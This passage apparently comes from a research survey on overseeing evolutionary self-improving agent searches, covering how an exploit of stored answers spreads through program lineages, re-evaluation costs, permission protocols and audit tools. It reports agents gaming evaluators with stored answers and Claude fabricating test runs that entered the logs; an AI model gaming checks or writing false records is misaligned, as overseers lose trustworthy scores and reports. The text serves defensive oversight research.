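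The team then marks program 4 and all its descendants (5, 6 and 7) as suspect and bars them from becoming parents. Hyperagents already has a flag for this. Tests on new lists show that 5 and 7 still depend on the table. The team can clear program 6, because it is as fast as before and its code shows that a later edit removed the table.

The simplest option is to resume from program 2, the last clean ancestor, but discarding everything after it would lose programs 3 and 6, which are also clean and are faster. The team should also correct the figures that guide selection. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, for example, program 4 would keep reducing program 2's chance of being chosen as a parent unless the team stopped counting it as program 2's child.

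In a long lineage, the team can find where the exploit first appeared by testing the middle ancestor and then repeatedly halving the range that remains. Six tests are enough for a lineage of 60 programs, provided the exploit was never lost and later regained.

Re-evaluation is the expensive part when the variants are agents. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so re-testing 20 agents would cost about $7,000, almost a third of the cost of the whole SWE-bench run. The rescored archives in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* showed that re-evaluation can be worth the money.

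Restoring old code does not undo what later agents did outside the search. If an agent had $100 to spend and its successor spent $60 of it, a restored copy of the original should have $40, not $100. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol that treats every restored copy as a new agent, so that the copy doesn't regain spent budgets or cancelled permissions. Cancelling an agent's permissions also cancels those of its descendants. The protocol made the intended decision in all 32 test cases, including when it managed an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine with one modified tool. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but none of them took place during a real search.

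### Influence outside the family tree

Program 8 in the table also contains the stored answers, although it does not descend from program 4. This could have happened if the search put program 4 in the prompt as a high-scoring example and the model copied the answers into program 8, a child of program 3. A team that checked only program 4's descendants would miss program 8 and probably resume from it, because it has the highest remaining score.

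Many systems allow this kind of copying. AlphaEvolve's prompts include earlier programs besides the parent. In Hyperagents, the meta agent can access the entire archive, including variants that can no longer become parents. Vesper's agents can search the history of every island. Ishibashi and colleagues point out that a program found this way is used only as a reference, not as a local parent. An agent can still copy code from it, however. Exploits can also spread through shared memory, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

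A variant with two parents needs two parent links in the record, but a simple tree allows only one. Zhu and Wang's protocol does not cover such merges.

One solution is to record every program that appeared in each prompt, as Pelleriti and colleagues do in their dataset, EvoTrace. But within a few steps, these links connect almost every program in a run. If each prompt contains the parent and four other programs, a variant can have up to 5³ = 125 sources three steps back, more than the roughly 100 programs in a typical EvoTrace run. The full set of links therefore gives too many possible sources, although the family tree alone gives too few.

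A text search for the copied code can narrow the list, but its reliability depends on the model that rewrites the code. In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to recognise a stolen scaffold after an evolutionary search has changed it. They hid a mark in a table by choosing the order of entries that were almost equally good. On average, 99.9% of the marked order survived each time Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the file, but only 0.2% survived with gpt-oss-120b, mainly because it copied a few rows and replaced the rest with a comment such as "same as original". In a system that used diffs instead of whole files, gpt-oss-120b preserved 96%.

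A model can also reuse the idea behind an exploit in new code, which a text search would not find. The safer choice is to re-evaluate the whole archive after fixing the evaluator, using the records to decide which variants to test first.

### Tools for reviewing long runs

A typical EvoTrace run has 99 edits, so a reviewer who spends five minutes on each needs about eight hours to read them all. At that rate, the 10,479 edits in all 121 runs would take about 870 hours.

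Reviewing only the winner's lineage is much quicker, because it typically has four edits in the programming tasks and six in the mathematical ones. This review can show how the final program got its score, but it misses exploits on other branches, including those that influenced the winner through a prompt. It may also come too late. In the earlier estimate for Vesper, an exploit took over the whole population within about 125 candidates. If a team checks the records every 200 candidates, a takeover could start and finish between checks.

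Several recent tools try to make this work easier. EvoReplay, which Pelleriti and colleagues built for EvoTrace, uses a language model to label each edit with one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, the model and a human chose exactly the same labels for 74.5%. None of the types is for exploits, and the edit that removed node 114's markers would probably count as a "refactor", a reorganisation that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

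*GigaEvo* (2025) uses a language model to explain how each change affected the score in a program's ancestors and descendants. The system uses these summaries to guide later edits, not to check for exploits. If the language model attributes a false gain to a clever algorithm, its summary could mislead the next model as well as a human reader.

*TraceCoder* (2026) links each piece of code to the failed test that prompted it and the model's explanation of the repair. Its evidence is three case studies. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that logs changes to an agent's rules as events, so a user can replay a run as it was before a change. The paper suggests this would suit self-improving agents but does not test the idea.

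The measured benefits so far concern efficiency. Pelleriti and colleagues used EvoTrace to find how often models restore lines they had deleted earlier, which became more common during 118 of the 121 runs. A brief search found no study of whether any of these tools helps reviewers find exploits sooner.

Ishibashi and colleagues also found no clear improvement in Vesper's scores when agents could search the database of lineage records. They suggest that the searches used up tokens and left fewer for new candidates. This explanation fits the smaller model's results, but the larger model produced over 60% more candidates with the database than without it.

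### What code and logs leave out

Agents write part of the record, and what they write can be wrong. Vesper's agents describe what they tried and why they think the score rose. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude made up test runs, and these became part of the logs. An append-only log prevents anyone from changing an entry later, but agents can still add false entries.

The outer loop should therefore record scores and tool calls itself. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents that revise their own instructions. The harness records the test case and the improvement that justified each lasting change, and stores them where the agent cannot edit them.

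Diffs also do not show what a model's weights have learned. The Darwin Gödel Machine's models stay frozen, so every inherited difference between its agents is in their code. Even so, the tendency to invent test runs came from Claude and does not appear in any diff.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could also rewrite the code that trains their models. The record would then include changes to billions of weights, which nobody can review line by line. Population-based training already has this problem. Its records can show which network copied which, and with what hyperparameters, but not what either learned, so researchers have to test the networks' behaviour instead. If they save the weights at each stage, they can run the same test on every ancestor and find when a behaviour first appeared.
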